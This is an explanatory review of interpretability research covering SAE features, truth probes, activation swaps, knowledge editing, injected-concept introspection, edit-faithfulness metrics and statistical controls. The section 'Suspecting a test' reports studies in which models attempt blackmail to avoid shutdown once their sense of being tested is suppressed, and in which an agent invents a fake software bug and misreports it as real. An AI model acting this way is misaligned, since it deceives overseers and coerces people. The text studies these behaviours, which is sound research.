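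The reconstruction is the same whether the general feature or the "lion" feature carries the first letter, but the effect of an intervention differs. If a researcher sets the general feature to zero, the first letter disappears from "lamp" but remains in "lion". If the model can still spell "lion", she might conclude that it doesn't use the first letter, even though her edit left the letter in place. Setting the "lion" feature to zero removes the animal as well as the letter. Absorption was more common in larger SAEs and in those that use fewer features at a time, so making an SAE larger doesn't solve the problem.

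Treating split features as a group can help with steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* found that features pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe tended to steer about equally well, and suggests adding them to the features chosen by their activity.

Researchers found a related problem with single neurons before SAEs became common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found neurons whose most activating sentences in one dataset shared an obvious theme, such as questions about the meaning of a song. In other datasets, the sentences that most activated the same neurons had different themes.

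The sentences that activate a neuron most can suggest different labels in different datasets, even if the neuron always computes the same thing. Suppose a neuron adds one point each for a question, a song title and a date. On a question-and-answer site, its top sentences might be questions about songs. In an encyclopedia, which contains few questions, they would be dated entries about songs. A label based on either list would leave out one of the three things that activate the neuron.

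The BERT study recommended testing neurons on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) followed this advice by drawing each neuron's top examples from at least two kinds of text. It also studied only neurons that promote one particular next token, because these seemed likely to behave more consistently. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest responses were confined to certain contexts. Lists of top examples also leave out moderate activations, which make up most of what later layers receive.

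### Truth or familiarity?

Better contrast data can rule out a specific rival label. Suppose a researcher calls a direction "truth" but worries that it only tracks whether a sentence sounds like something people commonly write. She needs true and false statements that sound common, and true and false statements that don't.

| | Sounds familiar | Sounds unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is the capital of France. | Ngerulmud is the capital of Palau. |
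| False | The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. | Ngerulmud is the capital of Peru. |

A researcher who looks for a truth direction by subtracting the mean activation on false statements from the mean on true ones can check how familiar each statement is by measuring the probability the model gives to its words. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 1 for familiar statements and −1 for unfamiliar ones. If all the true statements are familiar and all the false ones are unfamiliar, the mean difference is (2, 2), which weights familiarity as much as truth. If a tenth of the true statements are unfamiliar and a tenth of the false ones are familiar, it is only slightly better, at (2, 1.6). If each group has equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar statements, it is (2, 0), which has no familiarity component.

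The exceptions also provide the best test of an existing direction. A researcher can check whether true statements that sound unfamiliar score higher than false ones that sound familiar. In this simplified case, a direction for truth has an AUROC of 1, a direction for familiarity has an AUROC of 0, and the mixture (2, 2) has an AUROC of 0.5 because it gives every statement the same score. A result well below chance is therefore more informative than one at chance. *PAIR* (2026) used such a test on models that work through a task in several steps. Its hidden-state probe ranked steps consistent with an earlier mistake above steps that repaired it.

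Changing a logical connective can also change whether a statement is true while leaving nearly all its words the same. "Paris is the capital of France and Ngerulmud is the capital of Peru" is false, but it becomes true when "or" replaces "and". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though on several topics they did noticeably worse with "or".

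To test an intervention, a researcher needs two questions whose answers can differ, as in the experiment on harmfulness. For example, she could ask the model whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and whether people often claim that it is. Pushing along a direction for truth should change the first answer but not the second.

Familiarity is only one of the properties that a probe might detect instead of truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) had models play characters with false beliefs, and many truth probes failed to detect the false statements these characters made. In the role-play, a false statement is also likely text, matches the character's beliefs and follows the instructions. Any of these three properties could have misled the probes, so the researchers built a separate dataset for each one, in which that property and truth are negatively correlated.

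Each new rival doubles the number of combinations, so truth and ten rivals, with two values each, give 2,048 kinds of statement. Some of these are hard to find. Familiar falsehoods, for example, are often popular misconceptions about science or history, so using them to remove a difference in familiarity may introduce a difference in subject.

A feature labelled "true" may instead represent what well-informed people believe. This alternative is especially hard to rule out because people decide which statements in a dataset count as true, so the two concepts agree on every example they label. To separate them, researchers need cases that they can check by other means, such as long calculations or facts discovered only after the labelling. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested a related distinction using false claims that people believed in an earlier era. The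 direction separating these from false claims that people did not believe was almost perpendicular to the truth probe. This makes it less likely that the probe tracked whether anyone had ever believed a claim, but the paper notes that it may still track likelihood or coherence.

No finite set of contrasts can rule out every rival label. Suppose a direction correctly classifies 1,000 statements as true or false, and only ten other statements exist. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign those ten to the two classes, and each gives a label that agrees with "true" on all 1,000 tested statements. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point formally about tests of a model's values, which cannot distinguish between hypotheses that predict exactly the same data.

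A researcher can reasonably dismiss most of the 1,024 labels because they are arbitrary and more complicated than "true". The troublesome labels are simple ones that nobody has thought to test, including narrower versions of the original. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on factual truth failed to detect sycophancy, and vice versa. A researcher who had tested only factual statements, however carefully balanced, would therefore have evidence for the label "factual truth" but not for "honesty".

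## Does an edited concept carry through to further reasoning and behaviour?

Researchers can also check an edit's label by testing what follows from it. Suppose a researcher edits a model's activations to change "Canada" into "Australia". If the edit changes the country the model uses, the model should also give Canberra as the capital, the Australian dollar as the currency and Oceania as the continent, even though she used none of these answers to construct the edit.

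Such consequences are better evidence than the output the edit was designed to produce. A vector could make the model name the wrong country just by raising the score of the word "Australia", as the earlier vector did for "great". If asked for the capital, the model would still answer "Ottawa", or perhaps just "Australia". It can answer "Canberra" only if its later layers look up the new country's capital. An edit that merely damages the activation could remove "Ottawa", but it would be unlikely to produce "Canberra".

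The questions must have different answers for the two countries. She would learn little from asking for the most widely spoken language, because it is English in both.

If the capital in the model's answer doesn't change, the model may have a second copy of "Canada" at another layer or token position and look up the capital from that. The edit may also come too late, after the lookup. If the input was a picture of a flag, the model may have learned to connect the flag to the capital without going through the country. Or the model may not have learned Australia's capital, which is the only explanation the researcher can rule out just by asking it.

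A successful edit can also be misleading. "Australia" and "Canberra" often occur in the same texts, so a direction for the country may partly represent the capital. The edit would then supply the answer directly, without the model having to look up the capital.

### Facts that change alone

Researchers met this problem when they began to edit facts permanently in a model's weights. Changing one fact requires changes to related facts, which Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. For example, if an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also place it in Italy. An older benchmark had mainly tested whether an edit survived a rewording of the question. Cohen and colleagues built one that tests the related facts, and the prominent editing methods often failed it. Their benchmark covers only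 single edits and effects at most two steps from the edited fact.

Some of these failures could occur even when the edit is not superficial. A model may have learned that the Eiffel Tower is in France from sentences that never mention Paris. Its answer about the country would then not depend on the city, so a complete edit to the city could leave "France" in place. But the edit may also be superficial, since rank-one edits can work in layers that do not appear to store the fact.

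Later work investigated why some related facts change after an edit and others don't. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) tested whether success on related facts correlates with a measure of gradient similarity. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) also uses "ripple effect" for the opposite problem, in which an edit changes facts it should have left alone, and attributes these side effects mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites one method that spreads an edit by applying logical rules and another that predicts ripple effects from how entangled the representations are.

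### Swapping the middle step

Editing activations can test consequences more directly, because a researcher can change a concept after the model infers it and before the model uses it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

Gurnee and colleagues began by finding a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Shafran and Geva's Jacobian describes how a small push changes the output in one context. Gurnee and colleagues averaged a similar matrix over 1,000 prompts and included the push's effects at later token positions. The direction for "spider" is the one that most increases the model's tendency, across many contexts, to say "spider" now or later. This method, called the Jacobian lens, becomes the logit lens if the averaged matrix is replaced with the identity matrix.

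To swap two concepts, they write the activation as

h = a·v_spider + b·v_ant + rest,

and exchange a and b. With a = 3 and b = 0.5, the edited activation has 0.5 units of "spider", 3 units of "ant" and the same remainder as before. Unlike an interchange intervention, this requires no second run on a text about ants, so it cannot copy an answer from such a run.

One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. After the swap, the model's top answer changes from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts like this one, swapping in a random alternative from the same category made the answer for that alternative the model's top answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

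Gurnee and colleagues considered whether the direction for "ant" already partly encodes "6". They compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers themselves, at different depths. If the animal's direction worked only by supplying the number, both swaps should take effect in the same layers. Swapping the intermediate concept typically took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number of legs.

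The consequence test also requires one edit to work for several questions. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in 16 kinds of question, four for each category. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40%). These counts treat each question separately, so they don't show how often one swap changed all four answers.

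Swaps mostly failed where the lens had found little of the original concept. This follows from the formula, because if a is only 0.6 and b is 0.5, exchanging them hardly changes the activation, however much the model relies on the concept. Swaps worked best for countries, which had the strongest readings, and poorly for number words, which had the weakest. The failures don't show that the model makes no use of small numbers, since it may process them along directions that the lens misses.

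Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes to 101, but the doubled edit no longer exchanges the two amounts. In the example with a = 3 and b = 0.5, it gives −2 units of "spider" and 5.5 of "ant", which is more "ant" than there was "spider" originally. The extra successes are therefore weaker evidence about what the model does with ordinary activations.

### Which part of the representation matters

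The directions from the Jacobian lens are chosen for their effect on the model's output, so they might miss much of a concept. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues built a separate direction for each intermediate concept. For "China", they averaged activations over prompts with different clues implying China and different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts. They split the result into the part that a combination of 25 lens directions could reproduce and the remainder.

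| Part swapped | Share of variance | Predicted answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two names | – | 60% |
| Part that 25 lens directions reproduce | about 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | about 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens part held at its original value | about 85–90% | 6% |

In the last row, Gurnee and colleagues stopped the later layers from moving the lens part, and the remainder's success rate dropped from 28% to 6%. The remainder had apparently worked mostly by causing those layers to rewrite the concept in the form that the lens reads. A researcher who looked only at the share of variance would have misjudged which part of the direction was important.

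This split may differ between tasks. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) describes a study in which Kawada and Kellis swapped the same two parts between runs where Llama and Qwen models accepted a supplied answer and runs where they did not. Swapping the lens part did not change the acceptance rate, but swapping the remainder lowered it.

### The same concept in different tasks

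Replacing one concept with another in a model's internal representations can change some uses of the concept and not others. Gurnee and colleagues found this when they gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never names its language and replaced the model's representation of "Spanish" with that of "French".

| Task | Original output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
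| Name an author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say "hello" in it | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it contains one French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to questions like the first four changed to match the swap almost every time, while the swap had little effect on the last two tasks. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model uses this representation for reporting and flexible reasoning but not for automatic processing such as continuing a text.

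However, the swap covered only the question's tokens. The passage's tokens still carried "Spanish", and a model can use those to continue a Spanish passage. The result shows that the edit missed something the model uses to write Spanish, but what it missed might be the same kind of representation at a different position.

Another experiment made the swap at every position. A model continuing text with lines of roughly equal length has to keep track of that length to break its own lines in the right place. When asked how many characters a line had, Sonnet 4.5 answered 46, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65. When the model was asked only for the number's first letter, the swap changed its answer from F to S. But the same swap did not move the line breaks when the model was just continuing the text. The lens found almost no numbers during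 that task, so the swap had almost nothing to exchange. The model still broke its lines correctly, so it must have represented their length in some other form.

So, as with Harding's tests, evidence that an edit changes a concept holds only for the tasks that the researchers tried.

### From one flag to another

Huang and Wang ran the test on models that take both images and text. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B the Canadian flag and asked for the country or its capital. Swapping the lens directions for "Canada" and "Australia" changed the model's answer for the country to "Australia" but left its answer for the capital as "Ottawa". A broader edit changed the capital to "Canberra".

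The broader edit swaps a subspace between two runs, as DAS does, with the Canadian flag in the base run and the Australian flag in the source run. Huang and Wang chose the subspace's directions in two ways instead of training it. One set covers different forms of the country's name, such as "Canadian" and the Chinese word for Canada. They found the other by searching for the lens directions that best reconstruct how the activation for this country differs from those for other countries. For Canada, this search gave a large weight to "maple", which ranked only 116th when they read the activation with the lens.

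Across 50 flags, the sets of name forms and the sets of directions from the search both changed nearly every answer about the country. For capitals, the broadest set of name forms, with about eight directions per country, changed fewer than half of the answers, while a set of only five directions from the search changed nearly all of them. Success in changing the country is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to whether an edit will also change the capital.

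One explanation is that the model looks up capitals from a representation richer than the country's name. But the edit might also copy the capital. The source run received the same question, so its activation already contains "Canberra" in later layers, and the edit covered every layer of the part of the model that produces text. Huang and Wang excluded the capitals' own tokens from the search, which makes direct copying less likely but doesn't rule it out. The lens directions aren't at right angles, so several related to Australia could together carry part of "Canberra". Gurnee and colleagues' swap avoids this problem because it uses only values from the original run.

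Huang and Wang's main control replaces the whole activation with the one from the source run. This always gives the predicted answer because the rest of the computation then repeats the source run. It does not show whether the chosen directions are special. To test that, they would have needed to copy random subspaces of the same size, which they did not do.

An edit can carry through to some answers and not others. Changing Ireland to Tunisia in the model's internal representations changed the capital to Tunis and the currency code to TND. Four of the six answers shown changed as predicted, but the internet domain and the telephone code did not. Across 51 pairs of countries, telephone codes were the hardest to change. An edit can also remove the old answer without producing the right new one. On a question that required a longer chain of reasoning, about the airport that serves the capital,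 changing Denmark to Jamaica turned "CPH" into "SIN" instead of Kingston's "KIN". A test that counted any change as a success would have wrongly counted this one.

Copies can hide a model's use of a concept, as a further experiment by Huang and Wang shows. They asked for the capital while showing a plain grey image, then restored the country's part of the activation from the run with the flag. They also did the reverse, putting that part's value from the grey run into the flag run. With 35 directions per country, restoring the part brought back the right capital in about 85% of cases. The part was both enough to restore the answer and necessary for it in only 15% of cases. So for about 70% of the flags, the country's part could produce the capital, but the model still answered correctly without it.

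The model might have used a second copy of the country's representation, or a direct link from the flag to the capital. Across nine models from three families, the larger models in each family depended less on the part representing the country. Failed deletions may therefore become harder to interpret as models grow.

The effect of an edit also depends on its token position. Huang and Wang describe a study by Zahedi and colleagues, who asked a model for the capital of the state or country that contains a given city. The state or country could be decoded from the model's representations both at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, but swapping it for another at the city's name changed the answer more often. By the end of the prompt, the model may already have retrieved the capital.

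### Naming an injected concept

Researchers can also ask a model about the edit. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first released by Anthropic in 2025, Lindsey (2026) added vectors for known concepts to models' activations and measured how this affected what the models said about their internal states. The models sometimes noticed an injected concept and named it correctly. According to a summary in Knowledge Atlas, a collection of notes on AI research, Claude Opus 4.1 did so about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength.

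A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a model that always claims to detect something would never miss an injection. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. Detection was best when the model spoke as the assistant it was post-trained to be, so they attribute the ability mainly to post-training.

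Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models and found that the models could detect something unusual even when they could not reliably identify the injected concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". The models also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the right concept.

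Suppose a model notices half of all injections and says "apple" each time. It will be right about half the time when the concept is "apple" and never otherwise. A test with many common, concrete concepts would overstate the model's ability to identify them. An absence of false alarms doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the model stays silent when there is no injection.

Gurnee and colleagues found a similar default. When they injected nothing but began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected an injected thought, the most likely next word was "elephant". When they injected the lens direction for "lightning" into the user's message, the model named lightning instead, and this worked for most concepts. The model did not say "lightning" before the point where its answer called for the name of a concept, so the injection did not simply raise the word's score everywhere.

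The model's ability to name an injected concept also depends on particular attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of heads in the middle layers that best pass lens directions from one token to another. When they removed these heads, the model named the concept in 9% of trials, down from 54%. Removing random heads from the same layers did not lower the rate.

A correct report therefore gives some support to the vector's label, because the model connected the vector with the right word in a new context. It does not show that the whole vector carries the concept. When Gurnee and colleagues split ordinary concept vectors, the lens part made up only 6–7% of the variance but produced almost all of the correct reports. A correct report also does not show that the model uses the vector when nobody has injected it. The model could correctly report an injected "Australia" vector and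 still give the capital as "Ottawa".

Training can make a model's reports of injected concepts more accurate. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model was trained to report injected concepts and then correctly named "volcano", which had not been used in that training. The model had learned to translate some activations into words, as a probe does, but this doesn't show whether its other computations use those activations in the same way.

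### Whose feelings?

Even when editing an emotion changes behaviour as expected, it can be unclear what the edit changed in the model. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the assistant. If a push along a fear direction makes the assistant more cautious, the model might be representing the assistant as afraid, or the user as frightened and in need of careful treatment. Asking the model how the assistant and the user each feel would help to distinguish these possibilities.

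Gurnee and colleagues found a comparable ambiguity when they asked Claude models to describe their own stream of consciousness. "Thinking" was among the lens's top ten words in 58% of the places they checked, and "feeling" in 17%. They then removed the ten most active lens directions at each token in a band of middle layers. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 still wrote fluently, but they used far less of the language of experience and described their processing in mechanical terms. Control edits of the same size left the language close to normal, so general disturbance does not explain the effect.

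But the models described other people in the same way, such as someone who has just opened a letter from a person they had not heard from in years. The descriptions stayed detailed and read like logs of events. The models' stories also contained less language about experience, though the writing was only slightly worse. The edit therefore changed how the models write about anyone's experience, so we can't take the mechanical self-descriptions as evidence of a change specific to the model's own state.

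### Suspecting a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers can check for this by suppressing the model's representation of being tested and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

Gurnee and colleagues edited Sonnet 4.5's representations in a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails. The assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The researchers removed the lens directions for 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation", from the model's middle layers at every token. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each.

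| | Unedited model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Says in its reasoning that the situation is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The drop from 71% to 3% is weak evidence that the model's belief changed. The lens picks directions by their effect on the model's output, so removing the ones for "fake" and "scenario" should make the model less likely to describe the situation in those words, whether or not it still represents the situation as fake.

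The blackmail attempts are more informative, because none of the removed directions represents blackmail. If the edit had no effect, there would be about a 1 in 10,000 chance of all 13 attempts falling in the edited runs. In the examples that Gurnee and colleagues give, the edited model reasons as if the shutdown were real, which is consistent with a change in how it understands the situation. They note that this agrees with earlier findings that awareness of being tested reduces misaligned behaviour.

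General disruption is still a possible explanation. The main results compare the edited model only with the unedited one, not with a model with 28 unrelated lens directions removed. The missing control matters because the model seems to rely heavily on lens directions. In a separate experiment, removing the ten most active ones across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. An edit that impaired the model's reasoning could also have weakened its reasons for refusing.

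The edit may not be selective either. In another of the study's transcripts, a model fails to find a bug in a program and decides to invent one, and the lens shows "fake" as it does. So the direction for "fake" seems to be active both when a situation is artificial and when the model itself is fabricating something. Removing it could weaken the model's recognition of its own dishonesty as well as its suspicion that it is being tested.

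The edited model still declined to blackmail anyone in 93% of runs, usually because it considered blackmail wrong, so its good behaviour in this scenario did not depend only on recognising the test. The other 7% is not an estimate of how often the model would attempt blackmail in a real situation, because there the model would still have these directions.

Gurnee and colleagues used a better control in an experiment on honesty. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write a short reflection on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. They tested it without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted a fake one. Haiku had to summarise the work so far, and another model scored each summary from 0 for an open admission to 1 for presenting the fake bug as real. The training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, and words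 such as "honestly" and "truth" became more prominent in the lens.

Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. If the edit had just made models worse at honest reporting, the untrained model's score should have risen too, and it had plenty of room to. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have depended on these directions.

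The result was less clear on a second set of tests, in which the model had hidden instructions to deceive a user. Removing 63 directions raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but also raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48. Some of the edit's effect on the trained model may therefore not depend on the training.

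## How can the faithfulness of an intervention be tested?

Edits are rarely fully complete or fully selective, so it helps to measure how complete and selective they are. Canby and colleagues score both properties from 0 to 1, which lets researchers compare very different kinds of edit on the same task.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

The scores come from validation probes, classifiers that read concepts from an edited activation but play no part in making the edit. For each concept, a validation probe gives every possible value z a probability P(z). The total variation distance measures how much two such sets of probabilities differ:

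δ(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|.

It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

Completeness compares the probe's reading after the edit, P_after, with the reading the researcher wanted, P*. If the edit should set a new value, P* puts all the probability on that value, and

completeness = 1 − δ(P_after, P*).

If the edit should delete a concept with k possible values, P* gives each of them a probability of 1/k, and

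completeness = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) δ(P_after, P*).

The extra factor makes the score 0 when the probe is still certain of one value.

Selectivity compares the readings for a different concept before and after the edit:

selectivity = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before)/m,

where m is the largest distance from P_before that any edit could have caused. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

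Suppose BERT has to fill in the verb in "The boy with the keys … the door", and a researcher edits its internal representation to change the subject's number from singular to plural. After the edit, the probe for the subject's number gives "plural" a probability of 0.9. This is 0.1 away from certainty, so completeness is 0.9. The edit should not have affected the number of the other noun, "keys", but its probe's probability for "plural" falls from 0.8 to 0.32. This is a change of 0.48 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.48/0.8 = 0.4. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is (2 × 0.9 × 0.4)/(0.9 + 0.4) = 0.55.

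If the researcher makes no edit and the probe is certain that the subject is singular, completeness is 0, selectivity is 1 and reliability is 0. An ordinary average of completeness and selectivity would be 0.5.

### Setting a value and deleting it

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on Wikipedia sentences of this kind. The table shows each method's scores in BERT's last layer, at the strength where the method was most reliable.

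| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Set a new value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Set a new value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Set a new value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Set a new value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Delete | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Delete | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

FGSM, AutoAttack and PGD use the gradient of a small neural-network probe to find a limited change that makes the probe predict the new value. They were the most reliable methods in the first nine layers, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three. The deletion methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer.

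AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but it pushes the activation across each classifier's boundary instead of only deleting the directions. Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion scores badly because its result doesn't occur naturally. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives an ordinary sentence, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the validation probes were never trained on such an activation.

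The formulas also make it harder for deletion to score well. If the probe assigns "plural" a probability of 80% after an edit, completeness is 0.8 when the aim was "plural" but only 0.4 when the aim was deletion. Pushing the edit further raises the first score toward 1 and lowers the second toward 0. A deletion must stop exactly at the probe's boundary to get a perfect score, while an edit that sets a value only has to go far enough past it. The comparison between the two is therefore less even than Canby and colleagues claim, and an edit that sets a value can have perfect completeness even if it went much too far.

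### Can a probe judge an edit made with a probe?

All six methods use classifiers to make their edits, and other classifiers then score the results. If both sets of classifiers make the same mistakes, an edit could score highly just by exploiting those mistakes.

To guard against this, Canby and colleagues trained the two sets of probes on separate sentences and chose the validation sentences so that the subject's number gave no information about the other noun's number. Linear and non-linear validation probes gave similar results. The more reliable edits also usually did more damage to BERT's choice of verb, a measure that does not depend on any probe. AlterRep cut BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero at most edit strengths.

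This answers much of the objection, but the two sets of probes could still share a bias that nobody thought to balance. Damage to the verb is also an imperfect check, because the gradient methods did the most damage at strengths where their selectivity had already fallen.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, made the edit without a probe, because a probe's boundary between singular and plural might differ from the model's own. Their method, HDMI, moves the last layer's activation in the direction that most raises the score of the intended verb relative to the original one. They still used validation probes to evaluate the result. They tested HDMI on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is much larger than BERT, and on Pythia-70M, which is smaller. On the Wikipedia sentences, HDMI's reliability was 0.87 in Llama and 0.89 in Pythia, compared with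 0.77 and 0.49 for AlterRep. The main comparison doesn't include a deletion method, so it doesn't show whether deletion also does badly in larger models.

HDMI's success shows that a high reliability score doesn't establish that the label is right or that the edit works through the usual pathway. To change "is" to "are", HDMI adds a multiple of the output vector for "are" minus the one for "is", so it promotes a word in the same way as the vector for "great". In the last layer, a probe for grammatical number may simply detect which verb the model is about to choose.

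Selectivity depends on which other concepts the researchers choose. For one group of test sentences, where the other concept was the type of preposition near the verb, all four methods in the comparison had perfect selectivity in both models. If the preposition type hardly varied in those sentences, almost any edit would have scored well.

### Changing one fact about a city

Researchers can also test an intervention by asking the model questions instead of probing its activations. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this for facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. It uses interchange interventions in Llama 2-7B, which replace part of the activation at the last token of one name with the same part from another name. Suppose the name is Paris, the source is Tokyo, and the replaced part is supposed to carry the country. The model should now place Paris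 in Japan but still say that people there speak French and that the city is in Europe.

The benchmark has two scores. Cause is the share of swaps after which the target attribute takes the other city's value. Iso is the share of questions about other attributes that the model still answers as before. The final score is their ordinary average:

Disentangle = ½(Cause + Iso).

An edit that does nothing gets about 50% on an ordinary average of Cause and Iso, because it leaves every other attribute alone. On names not used in training, swapping the whole activation scored 40.5%, SAE features 48.6%, DAS 56.5%, and a version of DAS that also rewards leaving other attributes alone 60.1%. SAE features did slightly worse than no edit, and even the best method was only about ten points better. Reporting Cause and Iso separately is more informative than averaging them.

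With ordinary DAS, a swap aimed at any attribute of a city also tended to change its continent and time zone. The extended version mostly prevented this, but it could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five methods that learned from labelled examples did poorly on the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model.

But the language may change because the edit worked. If the model infers that people in Paris speak Japanese because Paris is now in Japan, the edit has changed the country that the model uses to infer other facts. The same applies to the continent, since a country determines its continent. A new continent counted as a success in the flag experiments but counts against the edit here. Researchers should therefore test selectivity with attributes that the target doesn't imply, such as the city's population.

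### Locating a step in a calculation

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding where a model stores an intermediate step and scores each method by its interchange intervention accuracy.

One step in addition is carrying the one. 17 + 25 requires a carry because the units add up to 12, but 30 + 47 doesn't. If a researcher copies the part of the model's internal representation that stores the carry from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32. This is a good test because 32 is the answer to neither sum, so an edit that just copies the second sum's answer (77) fails.

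Answering a multiple-choice question involves two other steps that can be tested separately: finding the position of the right answer and producing its letter. Suppose the first question has options A to D with D correct, and the second has W to Z with X correct. Copying the position from the second question should make the model answer the first with B, the second option, while copying the letter should make it answer X. The table shows the accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B on school science questions and addition, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

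| Method | Letter | Position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88% (99%) | 74% (84%) | 54% (65%) |
| Selected neurons | 85% (100%) | 69% (82%) | 47% (58%) |
| Selected SAE features | 74% (94%) | 55% (67%) | 38% (55%) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS performs best overall and that SAE features are no better than neurons (single coordinates of the activation). But DAS did not lead everywhere, and in Gemma-2-2B all three methods averaged between 31% and 33% for the carry. The low scores could mean that the models don't add by carrying, or that the methods were applied in the wrong places.

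*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods substantially improved scores in a competition based on this benchmark. These gains are hard to interpret because a flexible enough map can make a network appear to follow an algorithm it doesn't use. The benchmark also keeps only questions the model answers correctly, so it can't distinguish the right answer from the answer the model represents as right.

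### Controls

A good score may still have an explanation that has nothing to do with the concept. Each of these controls excludes one.

| Control | False conclusion it excludes |
|---|---|
| Random directions of the same length | The direction is special, when any push of that size would have the same effect |
| Directions for unrelated concepts | The effect is specific to the concept, when any direction to which the later layers are sensitive would do |
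| The same analysis on a randomly initialised network | The model learned the concept in training, when the words of the input were enough |
| Equal side effects on neutral text | One direction controls the concept better than another, when the researcher only pushed harder along it |
| A distance check on the edited activations | The model normally works this way, when the edit created a state that no text produces |

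Random directions alone are a weak control because a mean difference for any concept usually affects the output more than a random direction does. A sentiment direction should therefore also outperform directions for other concepts, such as formality or verb tense.

To judge whether a result stands out, a researcher can count how many of B control runs have at least as large an effect:

p = (1 + number of control runs that match or exceed the result)/(B + 1).

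If 2 of 99 random directions raise the share of favourable answers at least as much as the sentiment direction does, p is 3/100, or 0.03. With 20 random directions, p can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes the formula for comparisons with randomised networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that researchers should likewise run their methods on networks that cannot contain the mechanism they are looking for.

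In one such test, the researchers trained linear probes for sentiment on BERT's activations for 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The probes did better than guessing at every layer, but they were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can probably learn which words tend to appear in favourable reviews. Among probes for parts of speech, only those trained on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than those trained on the random copies.

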